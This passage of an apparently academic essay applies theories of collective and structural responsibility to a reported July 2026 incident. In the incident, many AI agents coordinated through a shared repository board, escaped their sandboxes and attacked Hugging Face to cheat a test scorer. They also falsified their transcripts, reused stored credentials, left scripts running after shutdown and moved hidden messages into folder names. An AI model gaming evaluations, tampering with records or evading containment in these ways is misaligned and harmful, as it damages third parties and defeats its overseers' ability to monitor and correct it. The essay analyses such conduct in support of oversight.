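The parties could decide for themselves how to divide the work of repair. Dzah describes three siblings at home alone, the youngest of whom scatters toys across the living room. Normally he should tidy up, but if the siblings have agreed to take turns, the job belongs to whoever has that day. Companies whose agents share a channel could likewise agree on fixed shares of any repair bill before anything went wrong. Iwaki suggests something similar for global poverty. In a common forum, the affluent might accept that their links to the problem give them a special reason to act, but then divide the work according to what each can do. The companies would need to agree early, because after an incident each would know which terms favoured it.

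### Dividing the cost by its source

Collins has a more exact proposal for dividing the cost. She imagines five teenagers who do odd jobs together. While they are carrying a bookcase, one of them, Tim, is chatting and loses his grip. The bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a child's foot. Everyone should first lift as hard as they can, but a different rule should decide who pays the medical bill. Charging all five equally would be unfair to Dawn, who had watched her footing carefully, and would give each of them less reason to be careful next time.

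Collins would first split the bill among the sources of the group's duty according to their strength. She would then divide each part among the members according to how far that source applies to them. If wrongdoing counts for twice as much as capacity, two-thirds of the bill goes to wrongdoing and one-third to capacity. Tim pays the wrongdoing part alone, and all five share the capacity part according to what they can afford.

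Governments could approximate this with taxes. Collins suggests that if a state's duty to cut carbon emissions rests equally on causation, capacity and benefit, a third of the relevant taxes could fall on people who use petrol, a third on the wealthy, and a third on companies that profit from emissions. A fund for repairing damage done by AI agents could be financed in a similar way, with one charge on running the agents and another on the profits they bring in. Some firms would pay too much and others too little, as Collins admits of her own example, but nobody would have to trace every message between agents.

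Collins calls it a shortfall when part of the duty comes from a source that applies to nobody who could pay. She warns against concluding too quickly that there is one. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The company's poor organisation had led to an incorrect flight path, and no individual seemed to be at fault. Collins replies that poor organisation consists of things people do, such as turning a blind eye, believing implausible excuses and failing to install enough checks. Investigators of an AI collective should look at who dismissed the early alerts before concluding that nobody did wrong.

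If there really is a shortfall, Collins would make it up from the remaining sources. In her example, Australia owes Aboriginal people $1 billion in reparations, a duty based 50% on wrongdoing, 30% on capacity and 20% on benefit. She also supposes, while noting that it is false, that no living Australian took part in any wrongdoing. The wrongdoing share then drops out, and capacity and benefit rise to 60% and 40%, keeping their relative weights.

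The same method could apply to firms connected with an AI collective. Suppose repairing the damage costs $1,000,000 and the sources have the same weights as in Collins's example. The developer has 20% of the relevant capacity and received 60% of the benefit. The channel's operator has 50% of the capacity and received 10% of the benefit, and the hosting platform accounts for 30% of each.

| Party | Pays if the developer alone did wrong | Pays if no wrongdoer can contribute |
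|---|---|---|
| Developer | $680,000 | $360,000 |
| Channel's operator | $170,000 | $340,000 |
| Hosting platform | $150,000 | $300,000 |

If only the developer did wrong, it pays the whole $500,000 assigned to wrongdoing, plus $60,000 for its capacity and $120,000 for the benefit it received. If no wrongdoer can contribute, $600,000 of the bill is divided according to capacity and $400,000 according to benefit.

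The firms would pay the amounts in the final column whether the collective was a mere crowd and nobody did anything wrong, or it was a group agent that did wrong but has no money. An arbitrator could therefore divide the bill without first deciding what the collective was. The arbitrator would still have to decide whether the developer was at fault, because that changes the developer's bill by $320,000.

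The operator may reasonably object that its bill doubles because a wrongdoer is missing or penniless. Collins limits this increase, because each source can justify only so much. The firms have to make up the shortfall only if capacity and benefit alone are strong enough to require it. If those two sources could justify only $500,000, the firms would owe that much and the victims would go without the rest. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has reason to ask whether capacity or benefit counts for more than they first thought. Collins accepts that precise percentages will rarely be plausible and that people who disagree about them will have to compromise. Even so, the firms would have to say which source they disagreed about in order to do the calculation.

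### When no single organisation holds the duty

Collins's proposal is about how members of a group, such as a state, should share the burden of a duty the group already has. Miller similarly assigns the burden of addressing climate change to states first, as required cuts in emissions. But the developer, the operator and the platform may not belong to any group that could have such a duty.

In *Autonomous Military Systems* (2023), the philosopher Niël Conradie argues that military systems able to act without continuous human control will most likely work within a wider collective of people and institutions. We can therefore hold that collective responsible and then distribute the resulting burdens, which he thinks would close at least some responsibility gaps. His approach suits an army, which has a chain of command and a budget, and it would suit agents that all work for one company. It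 is less helpful for agents from twenty companies that meet on an open channel, because they may have no organisation in common.

Collins considers a case with several separate bodies. She imagines that Myanmar has brutally oppressed its Rohingya minority and that, generations later, the individual oppressors are dead. Australia is now best able to help the Rohingya, Bangladesh has the closest ties to them, and China has gained most from the original injustice. It would be strange if Myanmar had less of a duty than the others. Collins replies that we have to specify what each duty is for. Australia may have the strongest duty to assist the Rohingya in general, but Myanmar has the strongest duty to repair its own damaged relationship with them, because outsiders can do little to repair that relationship unless Myanmar is willing.

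This partly answers Brooks. Another company could have paid Hugging Face's costs after the July attack, and a more capable one might have restored its servers faster. But only OpenAI could explain to Hugging Face how its agents came to attack, and change how it trains and tests them so that Hugging Face has reason to trust it again.

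## The view that responsibility is shared across the system, and the duty to organise

OpenAI's links to the July attack were strong enough to single it out. If agents from a hundred companies had met on an open channel and done the same damage, each company's link might have been too weak to single it out. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that in a system of many AI agents, a chain of responsibility may not end in a single place, and that people are tempted to look for a human scapegoat. The political theorist Iris Marion Young studied similar harms in housing and the clothing trade. She concluded that everyone who takes part in the system behind such a harm shares a duty to change that system, even if nobody is to blame. Strangers who have no way of making decisions together will find that duty hard to carry out, so some philosophers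 argue that they must first organise.

### Young's social connection model

Young set out her "social connection model" in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and developed it in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). There she describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy cannot find anything affordable near her job, so she buys a car to live further out. She then finds a flat but cannot raise the deposit, because she spent her savings on the car. She may become homeless, although the landlords and agents she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. Young calls this a structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions combine to put a large group at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities.

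AI agents could produce a similar result. Suppose hundreds of landlords use agents to screen tenants, and the agents exchange ratings. One agent misreads a court record and gives a woman a low rating, other agents copy it, and soon no landlord in the city will show her a flat. Each landlord only wanted a reliable tenant. Even if the woman sues the first landlord and wins, the other agents will still have the low rating.

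Young contrasts her model with the liability model, which looks for a party whose faulty action caused the harm. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts the excuses that Young thinks the liability model allows. People can say that they did not know enough, were working for someone else, or had no choice because of competition. Governments can set minimum standards, but corrupt or incompetent officials may not enforce them. Young also thinks that blaming a few people tends to absolve everyone else and make people defensive when they need to cooperate.

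In Young's model, taking part in the process is enough to make someone responsible. Shoppers who buy clothes from sweatshops are not guilty of what the factory owners do, but they share a responsibility for changing the conditions that make sweatshops profitable. They meet it by watching what institutions do, speaking publicly about the effects and persuading others to act with them. Young keeps the liability model for people who have done identifiable wrongs, such as the factory owners, and adds hers for what that model leaves out.

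### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

Those who share a responsibility can owe different things. Young offers four guides for working out what each should do, and they apply to the tenant-screening agents as well as to the clothing industry.

| Guide | Question | Clothing trade | Tenant-screening agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | How much can this party influence the process? | Large retailers can set terms for factories | The developer of a popular agent can change how it treats copied ratings |
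| Privilege | How much does it gain from the way things are? | Shoppers get cheap clothes | Landlords save time on checks |
| Interest | How much does it stand to gain from a change? | Workers want safer factories | Rejected tenants want errors corrected |
| Collective ability | Can it draw on an existing organisation? | Unions and student groups can campaign | Landlords' associations can set rules for members |

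The parties with the most power often have an interest in leaving things as they are, so Young expects others to put pressure on them. Privilege overlaps with the benefit link in Miller's theory, but Young also means that well-off people can change their habits without much hardship.

Interest is the most surprising guide, because it gives victims a share of the responsibility. Young includes them because they know the harm best and have the most to gain from ending it. They need not pay for anything. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive pressed OpenAI to publish details that the whole industry could study, which is roughly the role Young gives to victims. But a rejected tenant may never learn that an AI agent rated her, so she can't act on her interest unless someone is required to tell her.

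The four guides do not produce exact shares. Young meant them for people who already accept some responsibility and want to know where to put their effort. A regulator who had to bill each landlord would need a more precise method, such as Collins's, which divides costs by their source.

### From unjust structures to harmful AI systems

Several writers have applied structural ideas to AI. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) accepts that a developer is likely to deserve some blame when a system causes harm, but says that economic incentives and company culture need attention too. The abstract of a talk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2024) criticises most work on responsibility for AI as "interactionist", meaning that it asks who is morally or legally responsible for a particular harm. The speaker would rather ask what individuals owe because they participate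 in the structures that produce injustice.

In the abstract of a paper on harm by artificial agents, Kuilman proposes that when no clear causal link connects the harm to anyone, we should ask who built up and maintains the ecosystem in which the agents operate, and hold responsible those with the most power, influence and privilege within it. Young offers similar factors as guides for people who already share a responsibility, whereas Kuilman uses them to decide who has it. Kuilman's approach is easier to enforce because it assigns responsibility to a few large companies, but a small firm that keeps a harmful channel going might be overlooked.

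Kuilman's *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), a dissertation on human control of AI, explains why causal links and knowledge are a poor basis for identifying who is responsible. A designer cannot anticipate every danger, and a technology influences its users without forcing them to act as they do. Kuilman concludes that deciding whom to trace a harm to also requires moral standards, and suggests that responsibility for a technology's influence on its users lies mostly with those who profit from that influence. The dissertation also describes how technologies become entrenched. Once most people drive, for example, towns and laws adapt to cars, and living without them becomes difficult. One of its remedies is to limit how many users a platform may have. A channel for AI agents could become entrenched in the same way, so the companies that use it would find its rules easiest to change while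 it is still small.

Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, connects responsibility more closely with position. She argues that unjust structures make agents what they are, and that this gives agents their power to change those structures. A landlord is a landlord only because there are property laws and people who need to rent. Likewise, a hosting platform can set conditions for AI agents because so many companies run their agents on it. An outside critic may understand the AI agents better but cannot set such conditions.

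Young's model is difficult to apply to the July attack, which was not a structural injustice in her sense because it did not put a large social group under lasting threat of deprivation or domination. The tenant-screening case fits her definition much better. To apply the model to theft or sabotage, we have to keep her claim that participants share a duty to change a harmful system but drop the requirement that the system be unjust. That seems reasonable, since people who jointly maintain a dangerous road junction have some reason to fix it even if it endangers rich and poor alike. But the model is persuasive partly because people like Sandy are wronged, so the duty may be weaker where only property is at risk.

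### The environment that agents share

The usual approach to AI safety is to make each model behave well. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, think this is essential but insufficient. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, fewer boats may turn back, because in the shared waters the boats that ignored the warning gained from doing so.

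Bariach and Law argue that AI agents are in a worse position than the captains because they have no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep them in line. They call the result an "unruly swarm", a population of agents whose interactions produce unpredictable behaviour even if each agent is aligned separately. Even if every agent is well aligned, the group may not be, and real environments will also contain badly aligned agents. They compare this with the state of nature described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose solution was to create a common power over people instead of trying to improve each person. Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

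In the fishing example, a change to the environment has to make it unprofitable to ignore the warning. If a boat gains $1,000 by ignoring it and a harbourmaster catches one offender in four, a fine of more than $4,000 is enough, even if the captains care no more about whales than before. AI agents may not respond to fines, but a channel's operator could remove offenders or withhold the data they want.

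Other writers have reached similar conclusions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that capable agents could develop problematic behaviour together even if none of them had an alignment problem. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* criticises the European Union's AI Act for evaluating models individually, as regulators did with banks before the financial crisis. *Agents in a Tangled Bank*, a law article, looks to environmental law for rules that apply to a whole system. A regulator can limit the total pollution entering a river as well as what each factory discharges, and could similarly limit the total traffic between agents on a channel.

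The July attack supports this view up to a point. The agents could not have built their board in the software repository if it had been read-only, and fewer of them would have looked for help if more of their tasks had been possible. But OpenAI believes that its training had also given the models a habit of working together. Changing the environment would have blocked this board without removing that habit, which could have led the models to build another.

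### Goodin and Barry's criticism

In *Responsibility for Structural Injustice* (2021), Goodin and his fellow philosopher Christian Barry reject two contrasts that Young draws. She separates liability for the past from responsibility for the future, and she associates the first with individuals and the second with collective action.

Suppose two developers sell equally popular tenant-screening agents. One has ignored complaints about copied ratings for two years, and the other entered the market last month. They have the same power, privilege, interest and collective ability, so Young's guides give no reason to treat them differently. Most people would ask more of the first developer from now on because it ignored the complaints. If Goodin and Barry are right to reject the first contrast, a regulator can consider that history when assigning future work.

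The second contrast also looks too sharp. Young holds that people can discharge a shared responsibility only through collective action. But a landlord acting alone could tell its own agent to stop using copied ratings, and OpenAI could isolate its test environments by itself. These steps are forward-looking, though they might not end the harm.

Young has a partial reply. She describes her model as *more* forward-looking than backward-looking, which allows for some of both, and she never meant it to replace liability. This narrows the disagreement, though whether people would take on the work without the threat of blame is a separate dispute.

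### When no party can do it alone

Some remedies do need several parties. In a multi-agent system, three kinds of company often control one part each.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in other settings | Retrain the model or stop supplying it |
| Platform | Which agents communicate, and when | Close a channel or cut an agent off |
| Deployer | The instructions it gave its agents | Withdraw the agents or change their instructions |

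Suppose agents on a channel are trading ways to get past banks' security checks. To stop them without also stopping thousands of harmless agents, somebody has to combine what all three companies know. The expected loss is $1,000,000 a year. Each company could contribute a measure that costs $100,000. All three measures together would prevent 80% of the loss, but any two alone would prevent none of it.

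| Companies that act | Loss prevented | Total cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Two | $0 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |
| All three | $800,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The capacity principle cannot pick out one company here, because none of them can provide the remedy alone. If one were assigned the task, it would waste its $100,000. Goodin's case of the two lifeguards is different, because either lifeguard could save the swimmer, so naming one helps.

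Goodwill alone may not solve the problem either. Suppose the developer cares about the banks' losses as much as its own money and thinks each of the other two companies has an independent 30% chance of acting. The chance that both will act is then 9%, so the developer's measure would prevent $72,000 of losses on average. That is less than the measure costs, so the developer doesn't act. If it thought each company had a 50% chance of acting, the measure would prevent $200,000 on average, and the developer would act. The threshold for acting is a chance of about 35% for each company. If all three companies are well-meaning but start below that threshold, none will act, and their doubts about each other will prove correct.

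They could negotiate, with each promising to act if the other two did, so that nobody would risk spending money for nothing. Even if the negotiations cost $60,000, the net saving would be $440,000.

Until they have done this, the three companies are an unorganised group, meaning a set of parties who could prevent a harm together but can't yet decide and act as one. Most philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. No company can prevent the loss alone, and the three can't yet act as a unit, so it can seem that nobody has a duty to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether, in such cases, we have a moral obligation to create a body that can act.

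### Held's strangers and the duty to join forces

Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act when any reasonable person would see what it ought to do. In one of her cases, passengers on an underground train watch one man strangle another. They are strangers, but together they could easily restrain the attacker.

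In another case, three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but there are several ways to do it and they disagree about which to use. In Held's view, they are not responsible for failing to take the right action, because it isn't obvious which action that is. They may still be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide between the options, because it is obvious that they need some way of deciding.

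AI companies are more like the people at the collapsed building than like the train passengers. Since the July attack, any company that lets its agents communicate with others has had good reason to expect that agents may organise. Companies may reasonably disagree about whether to restrict channels, monitor messages or change training, but on Held's reasoning they are still responsible for setting up a way to decide. Her argument is weaker for the period before July, when most companies had not seen the danger and the early warnings were inside OpenAI.

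The three passers-by can also find one another more easily than the companies can, because they are standing in the same street. A developer may not know who deploys its model, and a deployer may never have heard of the other companies on its channel. But the companies have more time, since they can organise before anyone needs help.

In *The Duty to Join Forces* (2019), Frank Hindriks explains the duty in terms of what each individual owes. He agrees that someone who lacks the control to prevent a harm has no obligation to prevent it alone. But if several people could prevent it together, each of them often has a duty to approach the others, try to convince them to help and then take part in a coordinated effort. The three companies could approach one another with a phone call. A company that seriously tries to convince the others and meets only refusals has not failed in this duty, although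 it should still do whatever is useful on its own, such as withdrawing its agents.

In later work on AI, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that talk of responsibility gaps distracts from what they call control gaps. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They propose a "duty of moral control", which is second-order, meaning that it concerns other duties or abilities, like a hospital's duty to make sure its surgeons can do their job. The duty to organise has a similar role, because companies that fulfil it gain control that none of them had before.

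### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Held speaks of the collection itself as responsible, but Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group becomes such an agent only when it has enough structure. Where no structured group exists, each individual has a "collectivization duty" to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to prevent the harm.

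The philosopher Bill Wringe defends the opposite view in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) and later papers. He distinguishes the subject of an obligation, which has it, from its addressees, whose choices it has to guide. The addressees must therefore be agents, but the subject may be a group that is not an agent, as long as its members are. On this view, the three companies can together have an obligation to protect the banks today, and each has to work out what that obligation requires of it.

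Felix Pinkert also defends obligations without group agency in *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014), focusing on what several agents can do jointly. Two strangers can lift a fallen bicycle rack that neither could lift alone, without first becoming a new agent. If the critics think such groups lack the ability to act, the members' joint ability may be enough.

The two sides would judge some failures differently. Suppose the three companies each make a sincere proposal, but the proposals are incompatible, and the banks lose money while the companies negotiate. On Wringe's view, the companies together had an obligation to protect the banks and have not met it. On Collins's view, each company had only a duty to take steps towards forming a group, and all three may have done so. The banks might find it unsatisfying that, on this view, nobody has failed them. Collins can reply that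 the steps have to respond to what the others are doing, so a company that repeats its own proposal and ignores the other two has not done enough.

Collins's position makes it clearer whom to approach, because a regulator can write to a developer but not to an unorganised group. Wringe's position better explains why the companies should organise at all, because on that view they already have something to do together. On either position, the developer, the platform and the deployer each have to start organising now, so a regulator can ask them to do so without first settling the dispute.

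### What organising would require

Organising begins when someone notices the problem and tells the others. Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all members of a community that can discuss its problems share responsibility for finding them and for making sure that someone assigns the necessary tasks. They share this responsibility before anyone has a particular job. Apel's idea is very broad, but Buddeberg adds that people's shares vary with their power to act. On that basis, the platform should usually be the first to alert others to a suspicious channel, because it can see which agents are using it.

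The platform needs someone to call. OpenAI and Hugging Face contacted each other within days of the July attack but took longer to realise that they were dealing with the same incident. Companies on a shared channel could keep a list of contacts who answer at any hour and use a common format for describing suspicious activity.

They also need a reason to disclose problems. The NDTV opinion article *Rogue Agents No Longer A Theory. World Must Regulate Agentic AI Now* relays a Reuters report that from May 2026 OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board with more than 15,000 edits. According to the article, OpenAI knew for weeks and told no one. The wiki's operators could remove edits and OpenAI could stop its agents, but they could not plan a joint response while OpenAI kept quiet.

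Companies have understandable reasons to stay silent. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, examines how firms pass on risks, avoid liability and depend on one another's resources, and how this affects victims' chances of redress. A deployer that relies on one developer's model may hesitate to accuse that developer. A regulator could encourage early warnings by promising not to penalise a company for sharing one, while leaving it liable for any fault the warning reveals.

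Next, the companies have to agree on how to decide. If a channel has forty deployers, they can't hold a vote in the middle of an attack. They might agree in advance that the platform can suspend any agent for 24 hours, but that a longer suspension needs the consent of the developer and most of the affected deployers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry May sets two conditions for collective action. The members must be related in a way that lets each do what it could not do alone, and some of them must have authority to represent their actions as the group's. A contract and a small committee could be enough to meet both conditions.

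The companies' plans also have to fit together. The philosopher Michael Bratman says that people who share an intention have "meshing" plans, which they can all carry out without getting in one another's way. Suppose the developer wants to leave the suspicious agents running for an hour to learn what they are doing, while the platform wants to cut them off at once. Both want to protect the banks, but the platform's plan would ruin the developer's. They should agree beforehand how long anyone may watch a harmful agent before stopping it.

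Each company then has to give people the power to do their part. Each deployer, for example, must name someone who can say whether an agent is following its instructions. According to Buddeberg, a person overseeing AI needs enough understanding of the system, knowledge of the moral and legal issues, and freedom from time pressure. The last condition is hard to meet in an emergency. Making the first suspension short and easy to reverse helps, because the person can then take longer to decide whether to extend it.

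Some companies will refuse to join. A platform can make membership a condition of using its channel, which works if deployers have no alternative. But a large platform could use that power to impose terms that mainly suit itself, and competition law in many countries limits what rivals may agree to. A public body may therefore have to call the companies together, approve the rules and keep the arrangement open to small firms. Buddeberg cites the European AI Office as one institution that can make sure such discussions happen.

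Finally, the companies should test the arrangement and maintain it between incidents. A practice alert would show whether the contacts answer, whether the platform can match an account to a deployer, and how long a suspension takes. If the platform can now do the whole task alone at low cost, the group is no longer needed for it.

### Two groups that may lack agency

The AI agents on a channel might not form a group agent, and the companies that ought to restrain them might not form one either. In July, the agents organised faster than the companies did, within hours of one agent's request for help. Apart from their purpose, they acted much as Held wanted her passers-by to act, as strangers with a common problem who created a way to tackle it together.

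That similarity does not give AI agents a duty to organise. Held's argument concerns people who can see what a reasonable person would see and judge that they ought to act. Collins and Wringe disagree about whether the group has to be a moral agent, but both assume that its members are moral agents, and nobody has shown that AI agents are. When a developer instructs agents to watch one another and report misconduct, it is giving them a task, and it remains responsible for whether the task gets done.

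The companies consist of people who can understand the danger, answer for their choices and change how they work together, so they can repair their lack of organisation.

It is harder to say who should organise when an agent has no traceable owner, the case that most concerns Leibo and colleagues. But if such an agent runs on rented servers and uses a commercial model, the hosting company and the model's supplier can still contact each other, compare what they know about the agent and agree on who will shut it down.

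## Which oversight tasks need an answer about agency

Once the companies on a shared channel have organised themselves, they still need to know something about the agents to decide what to do about them. A householder with a wasps' nest in her roof has a similar problem. She needs to know which holes the wasps use and what they will do if she blocks one, because trapped wasps may chew through the bedroom ceiling. She can deal with the nest without deciding whether an insect colony is a single organism, a question on which biologists disagree.

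An overseer of an AI collective can ask which agents and channels belong to the collective (boundary), how the rest will behave if someone stops one part (prediction), and whether the collective is an agent (status). People can easily confuse these questions, since "Is this one thing or many?" could mean any of the three.

| Task | Boundary | Prediction | Verdict that the collective is an agent |
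|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Needed | Some: agents may alter the records | Not needed |
| Notifying | Needed, mainly to find who is affected | Some: who may be next | Not needed |
| Repairing | Needed | Some: agents may undo the repair | Not needed |
| Isolating | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Preventing recurrence | Needed, and it must include later agents | Needed | Not needed |
| Predicting | Needed | This is the task itself | Not needed, but the overseer may have to attribute aims |
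| Deterring | Needed | Needed | Needed only to justify a penalty as deserved |

The entries for predicting and deterring are the most open to dispute.

### Recording, notifying and repairing

Recording has to begin before anyone knows which agents will matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They also had to find the agents' messages among about 20 million entries in the part of the software repository that served as the main board. About 1.2 million of those entries began with "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. Some agents had also communicated through other parts of the repository, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. Deciding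 whether the collective was an agent would not have helped anyone find these messages.

The person keeping the records does have to predict whether agents will tamper with them. Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July, so the record keeper should store logs where agents cannot change them.

Good records also show who did what. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for the repository, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared tools for tracing actions to particular agents or the people behind them, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and reversing harmful actions. One such tool is an identifier for each agent. A developer could give every running copy of a model its own identifier and let others decide later whether seventeen copies make one agent.

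*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* uses Promise Theory, an account of cooperation in which no agent can make promises on another's behalf. Each agent decides whether to accept what another offers, so the receiver is responsible for acting on it. If one agent posts a stolen password and another uses it, the second agent is responsible for choosing to use it. An overseer who also logged each offer and acceptance could trace a harm through a collective without treating the collective as an agent. But the log would not explain why so many agents accepted. If training had disposed all of them to do what other agents ask, the overseer would have to examine the developer's role too.

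Notifying people requires even less knowledge of the collective. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system", when the company did not know who ran it. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes a single agent. Read literally, that undercounts the agents by a factor of about 700. The warning was still useful, because customers mainly needed to know which data and credentials someone had reached.

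Repairs also concern particular machines and credentials. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face closed the routes used to run the attacker's code, removed the attacker's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. To find out what needed repair, the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

The boundary also has to extend over time. The agents that regained control of the repository on 19 July used credential-signing material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a hidden program running there, because they could produce new credentials at any time. A repair that covers only the agents now running can therefore miss what earlier ones left behind.

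### Isolating agents and preventing a repeat

To isolate part of a collective, an overseer has to predict what the rest will do. The July record gives mixed evidence about whether removing the leaders is enough. The attack lost momentum once its eleven main coordinators had stopped, but many ordinary members stopped at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much losing the coordinators mattered. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator of a renewed effort to hack OpenAI's own repository, and agents again obtained administrator credentials there. So the collective could replace a coordinator, at least for a different project.

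Stopping an agent may not end its influence. Some of the July agents left scripts to run after they had submitted their work and shut down. The scripts were meant to send details of the scoring program to the board when that program read a certain file. Several attempts failed or set off false alarms, but one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program. The agent that left that script gained nothing from it. An overseer would have missed this if they had assumed that each agent cared only about its own task and could do nothing once it had stopped.

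Preventing a repeat requires predicting the behavior of agents that may not be running yet. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the routes that agents had used to get out. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but about 35 hours later an agent reached a public website. Agents had previously left messages in files, but on the next message board they put them in folder names. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about without predicting that agents would find others.

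A failed prediction like this can change who should act. In the earlier example of a harmful shared channel, the operator was best placed to act because its measure cost $100,000 and prevented 70% of a $1,000,000 loss. If the agents move to another channel when the operator acts, and the measure prevents only 15% of the loss, the operator's net saving falls to $150,000 − $100,000 = $50,000. The hosting platform can cut off the agents on its own computers whichever channel they use, so the platform's net saving stays the same.

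| Party | Net saving if the agents stay | Net saving if the agents move |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $0 |
| Channel's operator | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Hosting platform | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If the agents will move, the platform should act. Nobody has to be certain about this in advance. If *p* is the probability that the agents move, then:

operator's expected net saving = (1 − *p*) × $600,000 + *p* × $50,000 = $600,000 − $550,000 × *p*

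The operator's expected net saving is more than the platform's $100,000 as long as *p* is below about 91%. An overseer who thought the agents were as likely to move as to stay should still choose the operator, whose expected net saving would be $325,000. The agents might also be able to move to computers that the platform does not control. If that reduced the share of the loss that the platform could prevent from 50% to less than 45%, the operator would again be the better choice, even if the agents were sure to leave its channel.

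The overseer could also find out by trying the measure for a month, which would cost about $8,300 if the operator's cost is spread evenly over the year. During that month, the platform could watch for the same agents on other channels, if it can recognise them. The trial would be less attractive if a month of harm could be catastrophic or if the agents would learn from moving how to avoid the next measure.

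*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes other ways in which interacting agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people do not want them to cooperate. The report names seven risk factors for these failures, including agents' unequal information, the networks that connect them and the pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others. Only one of the seven, emergent agency, concerns goals or abilities that appear in the group and not in its members. An overseer can therefore do much to address the other six, for example by changing which agents can communicate with each other, before anyone decides whether the group has goals of its own.

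### Whether good prediction requires attributing aims

The opposing case has force because overseers need some basis for estimating how likely the agents are to move to another channel. An overseer who asks what the agents are trying to achieve will expect them to look for another channel if they still need one, while one who sees the channel only as a leak will expect sealing it to end the problem. With hundreds of agents exchanging thousands of messages, nobody can work out each agent's next move from its code, so "they are trying to learn how the scorer works" may be the only description short enough to use.

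People who dealt with the July attack reasoned this way. Hugging Face's staff explained the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives.

Attributing beliefs and aims to the agents might even have revealed an easy way to stop the attack, one that someone who saw only faulty software would never have thought of. Hundreds of agents wanted to fool a scorer that did not exist. If OpenAI had corrected this false belief by convincing them that nobody would check how they obtained their flags, most would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. They would then have submitted the flags they had already worked out, which would have made the test results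 worthless but done much less harm than a break-in.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to accept all this without settling the collective's status. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and its physical make-up. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player who knows little about a computer's program and could not calculate its moves can still predict many of them, such as saving its queen, by assuming that it wants to win.

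Modelling something as if it had aims does not require giving it the status of an agent. A person can predict a computer's moves in a game by assuming it "wants" to win, without granting it any rights or thinking it deserves praise for winning. In the same way, an overseer could predict that an AI collective will look for a new channel because it "wants" to understand the scorer, and still decline to call it an agent.

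The reply works well for moral and legal status. Dennett himself argued in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) that being predictable in this way is only one of several requirements for being a person. Blame also requires more than aims, as List and Pettit's conditions show. A court could use a prediction about a collective without treating the collective as a party to the case.

This approach works less well for group agency. On Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations, because there is nothing more to having them. By List's explanatory test too, an overseer who could predict a collective well only by attributing aims to it as a whole would have good evidence that it was a group agent. She could not then keep using that model while denying that it was evidence about what the collective was.

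But she would get this evidence by doing the work. She can try the model without a verdict and replace it if its predictions fail. Similarly, the householder may learn a lot about whether wasps act as one while getting rid of them. So the reply shows that oversight can start before there is a verdict, although it does not permanently separate prediction from status.

Attributing aims to the members may also be enough. A model in which each July agent wants to pass its own task and is inclined to help other agents would predict the search for new channels, the gifts of information and many of the scripts left for others. The two models would predict different results if the operator gradually replaced every agent on a channel with new ones that had ordinary, solvable tasks. If the aims belonged only to the old members, the harmful project should end. But if the operator sees the newcomers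 read the shared files and continue the project, it will have to erase the files as well as replace the agents.

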